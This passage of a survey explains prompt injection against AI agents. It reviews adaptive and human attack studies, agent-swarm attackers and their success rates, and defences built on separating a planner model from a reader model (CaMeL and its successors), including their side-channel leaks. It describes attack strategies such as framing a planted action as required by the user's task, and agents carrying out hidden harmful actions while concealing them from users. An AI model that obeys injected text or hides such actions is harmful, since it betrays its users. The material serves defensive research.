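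He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, compared static and adaptive attacks on the same defences. They took the most successful attack of each kind against each defence and averaged the success rates. On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, the average was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks. These gaps may be somewhat too large, because they ran the static attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive attacks, which take more resources to run, on only 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable.

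### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

In the best-known demonstration, *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores them against the defended system, keeps the best, and uses the results to propose better ones. They ran this loop in four ways:

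- Gradient methods, such as GCG, work from the model's internal calculations.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model, rewarding it when its texts work.
- Evolutionary search has a language model write variations on the most promising texts so far.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition.

For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to succeed and gave it plenty of computing power.

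| Kind of defence | Success rate of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|
| Marking the data or repeating the request | Above 95% for both spotlighting and sandwiching |
| A safety prompt found by optimisation | 98% for RPO (jailbreaks) |
| Training on known attacks | 100% for StruQ, 96% for Meta-SecAlign, 100% for Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) |
| A separate model that detects attacks | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
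| A hidden check that the attacker doesn't know about | Above 80% for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Static attacks from AgentDojo had succeeded about 1% of the time against the prompt-based defences and 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's action as a step the user's task required. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against such a text, because the model treats the attacker's action as part of that request. Detectors missed similar texts because those texts contained no obvious attempt to override anything.

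Keeping a defence secret helped only a little. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time with a dummy task and looks for tool calls that occur in both runs. Attackers who didn't know about this design succeeded 76% of the time, and attackers who did succeeded 95% of the time.

Human attackers did better than the programs. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, they collectively succeeded in every case, while the search program succeeded in 69%.

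The twelve rates can't be used to rank the defences, because the tests used different models and tasks. They also don't measure how much work an attack takes. Nasr and colleagues deliberately tested only whether a defence could be broken, and they accept that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attackers. Even so, a developer who relied on the published scores would have been badly misled.

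Nasr and colleagues also draw a lesson from image recognition, where training on a fixed set of attacks failed and only training against attacks optimised during the process gave real resistance. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red and the adversarial training of Gemini 2.5 both follow that approach. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this training significantly lowered the success rate of attacks on Gemini, but added that no model is completely immune and that the aim was to make attacks harder and more expensive.

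He and colleagues tried it on two small models. They rewarded an attacker for finding varied ways to phrase an injection, and trained the model to check whether each action follows from the user's task. Six kinds of adaptive attack then each succeeded less than 10% of the time, and about 3% to 4% on average. By the standard Nasr and colleagues set, this shows only that these six attacks failed to break the defence.

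### 464 people against 13 models

The human attackers in that study faced add-on defences. A later competition tested how well commercial models without such defences resist human attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models for a share of $40,000 in prizes. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

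A participant saw the conversation up to the point of attack, knew which action to trigger, and wrote one piece of untrusted text, such as an email. In most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user an answer that didn't reveal it. In one scenario, a marketing email had to make an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail.

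Of all the attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0%, Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%, the open-weight model Kimi K2 at 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest, at 8.5%. These figures count only attacks that stayed hidden. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those.

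Even when few attempts succeed, attackers can still break a model in many scenarios. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. For every model, the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas when the competition ended.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. Attacks that had succeeded against a resistant model often worked on other models too. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which presented the situation as a simulation with its own controls, worked in 21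 scenarios and on nine models.

The participants succeeded most often when they imitated the model's private reasoning, the weakness that Ye and colleagues studied. This strategy worked in 4.3% of attempts, only slightly above the overall rate, so no single strategy explains the results.

Participants in the competition could see the victim's conversation, which real attackers rarely can, so their task was easier than usual. They also chose which models and scenarios to attack, which makes small differences between models unreliable.

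### A swarm of attacking agents

By the autumn of 2026, the competition's attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. The team, at Google DeepMind, wanted to know whether the models had learned to ignore commands in tool results or only to resist the attacks people had tried so far. To find out, they used a stronger attacker and gave it unusual goals, and they published the study in November.

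They built 100 scenarios, each with tools from two unrelated fields. In one, the user asks the agent to book a tutoring session. The attacker controls part of the booking tool's reply and wants the agent to record a particular blood pressure and heart rate with a health-tracking tool. An attack succeeds only if the agent's next turn calls the right tool with essentially the right values, which it is very unlikely to do by accident.

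The attacker is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a different strategy. An agent writes a text, tries it on the target and gets a score. It gets partial credit if the target calls the right tool with the wrong values, so it can tell when it is getting closer. The agents post notes on a shared whiteboard and can look up the best texts found so far. Each agent may try 20 texts per scenario, for a maximum of 320 trials.

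The researchers switched off Gemini's safety classifiers and every defence outside the model. Below are the shares of scenarios in which each model resisted every trial against a swarm run by Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest attacker.

| Model under attack | Resisted 150 trials | Resisted up to 320 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
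| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, open-weight models that do well on ordinary tests of ability, each resisted the attacks in only one of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 66, but the attacking swarm was still making progress when it ran out of trials. The swarm broke 13 scenarios in the first 150 trials and 21 more in the remaining 170. With only 100 scenarios, chance alone could move Gemini 4 Argon's 66% resistance rate by about nine points either way.

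The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash ran the swarm, Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 trials in every scenario. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 73% of scenarios, compared with 34% when Gemini 4 Argon ran the swarm. As an attacker, Gemini 4 Argon was better at making the planted action seem necessary for the user's task and at rewording text that had aroused suspicion.

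The swarm also benefited from experience in other scenarios. In the main tests, its list of strategies stayed fixed. When Kurakin and colleagues let it start with an empty list and add whatever worked, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 trials in only 5% of scenarios. They didn't report the same test against Gemini 4 Argon, so the 66% figure may overstate that model's resistance even to this attacker.

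### What a harmless goal can measure

When a model rejects an injected order to email out a password file, the test can't show whether it detected the order's source or only the danger. An order to record a heart rate looks harmless, so a model that resists it has probably detected that the user never asked for this. Tests with harmless goals therefore measure something close to what Ye and colleagues call role perception, and the results suggest that much of the newer models' resistance on older tests came from recognising dangerous requests.

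The same choice makes the results a poor guide to theft. A model that will log a stranger's heart rate might still refuse to send out a salary file, so the 34 broken scenarios can't be used to work out how many thefts would have succeeded. Kurakin and colleagues point out that harmless steps can add up to harm. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are routine tasks, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. However, each of their attacks had to trigger only one tool call, so they didn't test whether an attacker could string several together.

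A smaller experiment gives some indication of how much the missing factors matter. The researchers switched on Gemini 3.6 Flash's outside protections and ran a variant of their attack on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with GLM-5.3 as the attacker. It broke 6 of the 80 within 25 trials, compared with about 89% of scenarios within 150 trials in the main test. The goals, the protections and the number of trials all differed between the two tests, so the experiment can't show which of them made attacks harder.

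### What repetition does to a small rate

If every try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

$$P_k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

In 2025, single tries against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on a benchmark of strong attacks. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the rate would rise to 38% after ten tries and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were lower, at 33.6% and 63%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. According to Anthropic's system card for the model, the security company Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks that had worked on several models. Those attacks came from an earlier competition that collected 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, which Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*.

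The gap means the attempts weren't independent with a single success rate. The most likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Once the easy ones are broken, further attempts go mostly to the harder ones. As a hypothetical example, 63% of scenarios could have a 7.5% chance of breaking on each attempt, while the rest never break.

| Tries | Same 4.7% chance everywhere | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero | Reported for Claude Opus 4.5 |
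|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 34.1% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% | 63.0% |

The made-up mixture fits almost exactly, though other mixtures would too. It suggests that an average rate is a poor guide to any particular system's risk, which is higher than 4.7% implies for an agent that resembles the easily attacked scenarios and lower for one that resembles the hard ones.

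The remaining 37% of scenarios may still be vulnerable, because the benchmark repeats stored attacks, while an attacker who adapts can write a new one for any scenario where those fail. In the swarm experiment, successes were still coming steadily after 150 trials.

The same pattern appeared in Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% of the time within 200 tries. If the tries had been independent, success within 200 would have been almost certain. With safeguards, the 200-try success rate was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 tries.

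### The latest system cards

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives very different results for fixed attacks and for a trained attacker. Anthropic has since released a newer model, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

On 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its competitions, Fable 5.1 failed 0.1% of the time when the attacker had one try, 0.7% with ten tries and 1.0% with fifteen. With fifteen tries, the best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, failed 9.2% of the time, and most others failed between 24% and 53% of the time. In coding scenarios, Fable 5.1 failed 0.3% of the time with fifteen tries.

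Anthropic also had Gray Swan attack the models in 40 coding scenarios with Shade, an attack program that learns from experience. Gray Swan trained an improved version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken at least once in 200 attempts, with the models' reasoning switched on. The last column shows the results with added probes, which check tool results for injections before the model acts on those results.

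| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26%, 31 of 40 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68%, 27 of 40 | 90.93%, 40 of 40 | 18.21%, 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3%, 7 of 40 | 19.47%, 36 of 40 | 15.76%, 35 of 40 |

Sonnet 5 looked almost immune to prompt injection until the attacker improved. A low score against an adaptive attacker measures resistance to that attacker only, so it can go out of date as quickly as a score against a static attack. The probes cut successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded in nearly every scenario.

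Anthropic calls this test highly permissive, with good reason. Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios that Shade then attacked. A real attacker usually doesn't know the victim's set-up and risks detection with every failed attempt.

The Fable 5.1 figures also cover two models. When a request sets off a cybersecurity classifier, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. This happened to about 64% of requests in the test with the stronger attacker, and every successful attack was against the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. That is encouraging, but the classifier may have diverted the attacks most likely to work. The stronger attacker did succeed against Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, the previous Fable model, when those models answered requests themselves.

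Shade succeeded much less often when the models operated a computer through its screen. Only 2 of 2,800 attempts on Fable 5.1 worked, each in a different one of the 14 scenarios.

### How much the newer models have improved

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks against Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. In the later test for the Fable 5.1 card, with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 each resisted the attacks in all 110 browser scenarios. Without the safeguards, Opus 5 failed at least once in 7 scenarios and Fable 5.1 in 10. For this test, Anthropic reused attacks it had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the perfect scores don't measure resistance to an attacker who practises against the safeguards.

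New attacks also make fixed tests harder. The Decoder reports a 2.0% failure rate for Opus 5 after fifteen tries on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 card lists the rate as 4.8%, after Gray Swan ran further competitions and Anthropic added 670 attacks and nine scenarios to its report.

Models have still improved. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the competition's successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Attacks from the competition succeed less than 1% of the time on the newest Gemini models. In two thirds of scenarios, Gemini 4 Argon also withstood 320 trials by a swarm running on an equally capable model, with all outside help switched off. Most attackers have fewer tries, less feedback and a weaker attacking model.

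Attackers also can't easily practise on a different model, because attacks developed on weak models seldom work on strong ones. For example, the attacks developed on Qwen3 VL failed against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who wants to break a resistant commercial model will probably have to practise on that model, where its provider can watch for the attempts.

Users of open-weight models don't have that protection. Anyone can download such a model and practice attacks on it unobserved, and the open-weight models in the swarm experiment resisted in only 1% of scenarios. The best attacking model is also often on sale to the public. If attackers' models improve as fast as defenders' do, training may keep making attacks harder without making them impossible.

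## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

Training makes a model harder to hijack, but a persistent attacker may still find wording that works. Another approach is to assume that any model that reads untrusted text may obey it, and to divide the system so that this model can't do much damage. Security engineers call this privilege separation.

### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, applied this idea to language models by using two of them. A privileged model, the planner, takes the user's request and calls tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes work between them. When a tool returns untrusted text, the controller stores it under a name such as `$NOTES` and tells the planner only the name.

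With this design, the assistant in the meeting-notes example would work as follows.

| Step | What the planner orders | What the controller stores or does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the meeting notes | Stores the text as `$NOTES` |
| 2 | Have the quarantined model find Bob's address in `$NOTES` | Stores the reply as `$ADDRESS` |
| 3 | Have the quarantined model find the name of the document Bob wanted | Stores the reply as `$NAME` |
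| 4 | Open the file called `$NAME` | Stores the file as `$DOC` |
| 5 | Email `$DOC` to `$ADDRESS` | Fills in the stored values and sends the email |

Suppose the outsider has added an instruction to the notes telling the assistant to delete the user's mail. The quarantined model may follow it, but it can only write text, which the controller stores as if it were an address. The planner never receives the instruction, so it can't add a step for deleting mail, however persuasive the wording is.

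Willison allows one exception to the rule that the planner never sees the quarantined model's output. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "urgent" and "not urgent", the controller can check that the reply exactly matches one of the options and pass it to the planner. Any less restricted reply could carry a new injection.

Willison also called the proposal "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner defeats it. It also treats everything in the user's message as trusted, including text pasted from elsewhere.

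However, the outsider doesn't need to add a step, because the plan already sends a file to an address. Their sentence can tell the quarantined model to give the outsider's address as Bob's and to name the salary file as the document Bob wanted. The controller then fills in both values and carries out the plan as the planner wrote it.

### CaMeL's labels and checks

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, used the meeting-notes request to point out this flaw and proposed a system called CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted the criticism and described how the system works.

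CaMeL's planner writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of the language Python, before anything opens the notes. In simplified form, the program for Bob's document looks like this:

```
notes   = open_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", notes, type=Email)
name    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, type=Text)
doc     = open_file(name)
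send_email(to=address, attachment=doc)
```

The stated type limits what the quarantined model can return. When the type is an email address, the program rejects a paragraph of instructions but accepts either Bob's address or the outsider's.

CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and attaches an information-flow label to each value. The label records the value's sources, meaning where it came from, and its readers, meaning who may receive it. These labels are the "capabilities" in CaMeL's name. Hardy's capabilities were references that gave a program permission to use a file, while CaMeL's are tags on data. When the program computes a value $z$ from two others, $a$ and $b$, the labels combine:

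$$\text{sources}(z) = \text{sources}(a) \cup \text{sources}(b), \qquad \text{readers}(z) = \text{readers}(a) \cap \text{readers}(b)$$

So anything computed from the notes counts as coming from the notes, and only someone who may read both inputs may receive the result.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a short function that someone has written for that tool. A simple policy for email might be:

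```
check send_email(to, attachment):
    if the user supplied `to`:                 allow
    if `to` is one of readers(attachment):     allow
    otherwise:                                 ask the user
```

Suppose the user, Bob and the outsider can all read the notes, but only the user and Bob can read the budget draft. The outsider has planted a sentence that makes the quarantined model return the wrong address. The program then runs as follows.

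| Value | Content | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| `notes` | The notes, with the planted sentence | Shared notes | User, Bob, outsider |
| `address` | The outsider's address | Shared notes | User, Bob, outsider |
| `name` | "Budget draft" | Shared notes | User, Bob, outsider |
| `doc` | The budget draft | Shared notes, user's files | User, Bob |

At the last line, the policy check shows that the address came from the notes and that the outsider isn't allowed to read the draft. The interpreter holds the email and prompts the user for approval. This doesn't depend on recognising the planted sentence as an attack, and the interpreter would also hold the email if the quarantined model had misread the address.

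If the quarantined model returns Bob's real address, the email goes out because Bob can already read the draft. But if nobody has shared the draft with Bob yet, the interpreter holds the legitimate email too, since both addresses come from the same notes. The user then has to decide whether to send it. Willison worries that people who get many such requests will start approving all of them, and that users will struggle to write and maintain good policies.

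This policy also leaves the outsider some influence. For example, they could change the document's name so that Bob gets a different file he already has permission to read.

### What the split stops and what the checks cost

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on all four of AgentDojo's sets of tasks as a comparison for their own defence. They kept CaMeL's policy checks on.

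| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 0.2% | 82.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 0.4% | 87.0% | 40.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 32.3% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 26.5% |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but GPT-4.1 and Qwen completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it. Nobody was there to approve held actions, so any task that needed approval failed. Some of those tasks could succeed with a real user, but the approval requests would interrupt that person.

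Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) measured the two parts of CaMeL separately in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. They ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, first with the policy checks off, which leaves only the split between the models, and then with the checks on. They also built a system that competes with CaMeL.

| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
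|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

The numbers of attacks differ because some runs didn't finish. Separating the model that plans from the model that reads stopped almost all the attacks by itself, and turning on the checks cut the number of completed tasks by almost half.

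These results probably understate the value of the checks. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call that the plan for the user's task would never contain, so the split alone should defeat it. In the other 47, the attacker could have used the plan, as in the meeting-notes example. But AgentDojo's standard attacks are written as orders to an agent that has tools. They aren't designed to make a quarantined model return one forged value, which is what the checks are meant to stop.

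There is less evidence about CaMeL's original evaluation. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) say it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, but the reference they give for CaMeL is a different paper. According to Garby and colleagues, the evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to follow a document's instructions for making a payment, a case that CaMeL's designers exclude from the attacks it is meant to stop. In the other, the scoring wrongly counted the attack as successful because the agent had quoted a hotel review word for word.

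CaMeL also uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent, according to its designers' figures, which Hempel and colleagues cite. Some of those tokens could be cheap, because extracting an address is easier than writing a plan. Willison notes that a small quarantined model could run on the user's own computer. The company that provides the planner would then never see the user's documents.

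### Six restricted designs

CaMeL tries to protect a general assistant. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They suggest building agents that can do less, and describe six patterns that prevent untrusted text from freely triggering harmful actions once it has entered the system.

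| Pattern | What it forbids | A task it still allows | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Tool results never return to the model, which picks from a fixed list of actions | Sending a customer a link to their last order | Nothing through a tool result |
| Plan, then execute | Tool results can't change the list of tool calls | Emailing today's schedule to the user's boss | Rewrite the email |
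| Map-reduce | Each document gets its own model, which has no tools and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Finding this month's invoices among many files | Get their own file misclassified |
| Two models | The planner can't read untrusted text, and the model that reads it has no tools | Sending Bob his document | Change a value taken from the text |
| Code, then execute | Untrusted text can't change the program | Notifying each of the user's regular collaborators | Change a value or affect which branch runs |
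| Context minimisation | The user's message leaves the context before the model writes its answer | Quoting a car's price from a database | Influence the database query |

CaMeL follows the "code, then execute" pattern and adds labels and policies. Context minimisation is mainly a defence against direct injection. For example, a customer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a huge discount can affect what it looks up, but the system removes the customer's message from the context before the model writes the quote.

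How much protection a pattern gives depends on the tools the assistant can use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that sorts a user's files and has committed to two commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Injected text can't add a third command, but it might get the assistant to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model examines each file and returns only a category from a fixed list, so a malicious file can affect only where the assistant puts that file.

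The restrictions also remove abilities that users want. An agent that writes database queries but never sees the results can't tell when a query has failed to answer the question, so it won't know to try another. The researchers list only one of the six patterns, the two-model design, for a software engineering agent.

### When the next step depends on the text

All these designs work best when the user's request determines the steps. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort requests by how much the user leaves to the text the agent will read:

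- The user gives the action and all its details, as in "pay Anna 50 euros for dinner".
- The user names the action but leaves details to the text, as in "pay the bill in this file".
- The user leaves the action itself to the text, as in "do whatever this letter asks".

Researchers tested ten defences of various kinds against an attacker that revised its injections based on which ones worked. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request left the choice of action open. A defence that restricts an agent to the user's intended actions has to identify those actions, and an open-ended request doesn't specify them.

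A planner can handle some uncertainty by writing branches in advance. For example, the program could pay a bill if the amount is under 100 euros and otherwise ask the user. An attacker who writes the bill can affect which branch runs, but can't add one. If the program has $b$ yes-or-no choices, the attacker can select from at most $2^b$ routes.

This protection disappears if the planner writes a branch for every tool. One of AgentDojo's banking tasks asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with the policy checks off, the planner sometimes wrote a loop that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The banking tasks have eleven tools, so three instructions could produce any of $11^3 = 1{,}331$ sequences of calls, before counting different recipients and amounts. The planner had never read the file,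 but its program gave the file's author nearly as much power as an ordinary agent would, and two attacks succeeded this way.

The planner could instead read the file and decide what to do next, but that would expose it to injected commands again. A program fixed in advance can't respond to needs the planner didn't foresee. For this reason, Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, where an agent has to keep planning as it finds new information.

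Garby and colleagues' own agent offers a compromise by letting its planner specify in advance that a particular value from a file, such as the amount on a bill, can be trusted. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its checks on. Across three models, it resisted all but 2 of 1,296 attacks. In both successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to pay as a file directed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request.

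No label could have determined what the agent should do in that case. The user had let the agent take the recipient from the file, so whoever wrote the file chose who got paid. The system could ask the user to confirm the recipient, or it could refuse to take payment details from the file, but then it couldn't pay legitimate bills either.

### Misleading answers and side channels

An attacker can also cause harm without a tool call, because many requests produce text for the user to read. When a user asks for a summary of an email, the planner has the quarantined model write it and the controller displays the result. A sentence planted in the email can make the summary omit a deadline or state something false. CaMeL's labels record that the summary came from the email, but not whether it is accurate.

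An attacker can also use the summary to trick the user into leaking data. In Tallam and Miller's example, a PDF contains an official-looking line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the summary repeats the line, the user might do it. In a similar trick that Willison described in 2023, the assistant shows the user scrambled text containing their private data and promises a funny picture if they paste it into a website. Tallam and Miller suggest scanning each answer for such instructions before displaying it, but an attacker can reword an instruction to get past a scanner.

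Private data can also leak through a side channel, which is some observable effect of a program other than its intended output. Tallam and Miller describe three kinds:

- **Repetition:** if a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the website's owner can count the visits.
- **Errors:** if a program fails only when a secret meets some condition, the failure reveals that the condition was true.
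- **Timing:** if a program takes longer for some secrets than for others, the delay gives information about the secret.

Garby and colleagues found leaks of this kind in CaMeL itself. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" if the user's bank balance is below a threshold. CaMeL marks the flag as secret only if the program makes that change. Otherwise the flag stays public, even though its value reveals that the balance is not below the threshold. A later line can then send an email if the flag is "rich", and the policy check allows the email.

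CaMeL can also leak data when it retries a failed plan. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and the loop that starts the next attempt runs outside the interpreter that tracks the labels. Fourteen such facts are enough to identify a four-digit PIN, since a PIN has 10,000 possible values and $2^{14} = 16{,}384$.

These leaks require a program with a particular structure, and the planner writes the program before seeing any untrusted text. An outsider who can only edit the meeting notes can't insert a loop that counts out a PIN. They would have to rely on the planner accidentally writing an exploitable program, or get the user to paste a malicious request. Garby and colleagues also found a more ordinary bug that seems easier to trigger. When a program inserts an untrusted value into longer text, CaMeL treats the result as trusted. Planners routinely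 write programs that do this, for example to put a name into a greeting.

Developers can fix individual bugs, but CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is complete. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents. They proved, with a computer checking each step, that secrets can't affect a program's public outputs except by affecting whether the program finishes. This guarantee holds only if developers label the sources correctly and put checks on the right tools.

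### Checking the plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its policies to each tool call as the program runs. If the last call breaks a policy, the earlier steps have already used tokens and may have changed things. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs.

CaMeLoT turns the planner's program into a map of the possible states and the steps between them. A model checker, which is a program that searches such a map for violations, then tests it against rules like this one:

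$$\text{AG}(\text{send message} \Rightarrow \text{recipient trusted})$$

AG means "at every point on every possible path". A rule can also require something to happen later. For example, a security team might insist that every incident ticket is eventually resolved or passed on:

$$\text{AG}(\text{ticket opened} \Rightarrow \text{AF}(\text{ticket resolved or escalated}))$$

AF means "at some point on every path". CaMeL's policies can't easily express this rule because they check only the current call. If a plan breaks a rule, the model checker produces a path where the violation occurs, which the planner uses to repair the plan.

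For the meeting notes, the check is imprecise because it runs before Bob's address is known. The address will come from the quarantined model, so the rule about trusted recipients rejects the plan even if nobody has tampered with the notes. The planner can't fix the plan unless the user supplies the address. Nikolaou and colleagues keep CaMeL's own checks because these can run once the address is known and compare it with the list of people allowed to read the document.

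They managed to rewrite 22 of CaMeL's 28 source-based policies for AgentDojo as rules that CaMeLoT can check in advance. They then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks without any injections, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan failed to do what the user wanted under both systems. The systems agreed on 59 of the other 75, allowing 42 and blocking 17. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL had information available only at run time.

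In a second experiment, the researchers wrote seven unsafe versions of a plan for handling a security alert. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the result shows that CaMeLoT covers more kinds of rule, but not that it stops more injections. It would be most useful for catching a planner's own mistakes early, such as isolating a computer from the network without the required approval.

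### Several agents

Many systems divide work among agents that each have their own tools, and one agent may pass untrusted text to another in a request. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a system is secure if every agent runs CaMeL. One of them, Ilia Shumailov, also worked on CaMeL.

The researchers built a system in which an orchestrator directs a database agent and a notification agent. A user asks the system to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack, a workplace chat service. An attacker has planted a command in the database to email the same information to an outside address. The planners of the orchestrator and the database agent never receive the command, so their plans don't change. But the orchestrator's program puts the summary, which contains the command, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner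 treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user and adds an email to the attacker. The researchers call this "boundary laundering", because text that was untrusted in one agent becomes trusted in the next.

Running CaMeL in every agent stops some attacks between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues tried the OMNI-LEAK attack, in which text planted in a public table makes a database agent read a private table. The attack failed in all five trials because the database agent's planner never received the planted text.

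The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and data. The message contains instructions, which the receiving planner reads. The data travels separately as named values that this planner can use but can't see. The interpreter blocks any message that depends on a tool result, and labels stay attached to the data as it moves between agents. In the example, the notification agent would get an instruction to send "the provided content" to Julie, and the summary would be passed separately as a named value.

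The researchers then divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that got past individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. These were AgentDojo's static attacks, and GPT-5.5 had resisted every one without CaMeL, so multi-CaMeL's perfect result is weak evidence that it would stop stronger attackers. Its design is better evidence, because it keeps untrusted text away from every planner as long as the interpreter tracks that text correctly. But multi-CaMeL uses CaMeL's interpreter, and the researchers acknowledge that it can miss the same skipped branches.

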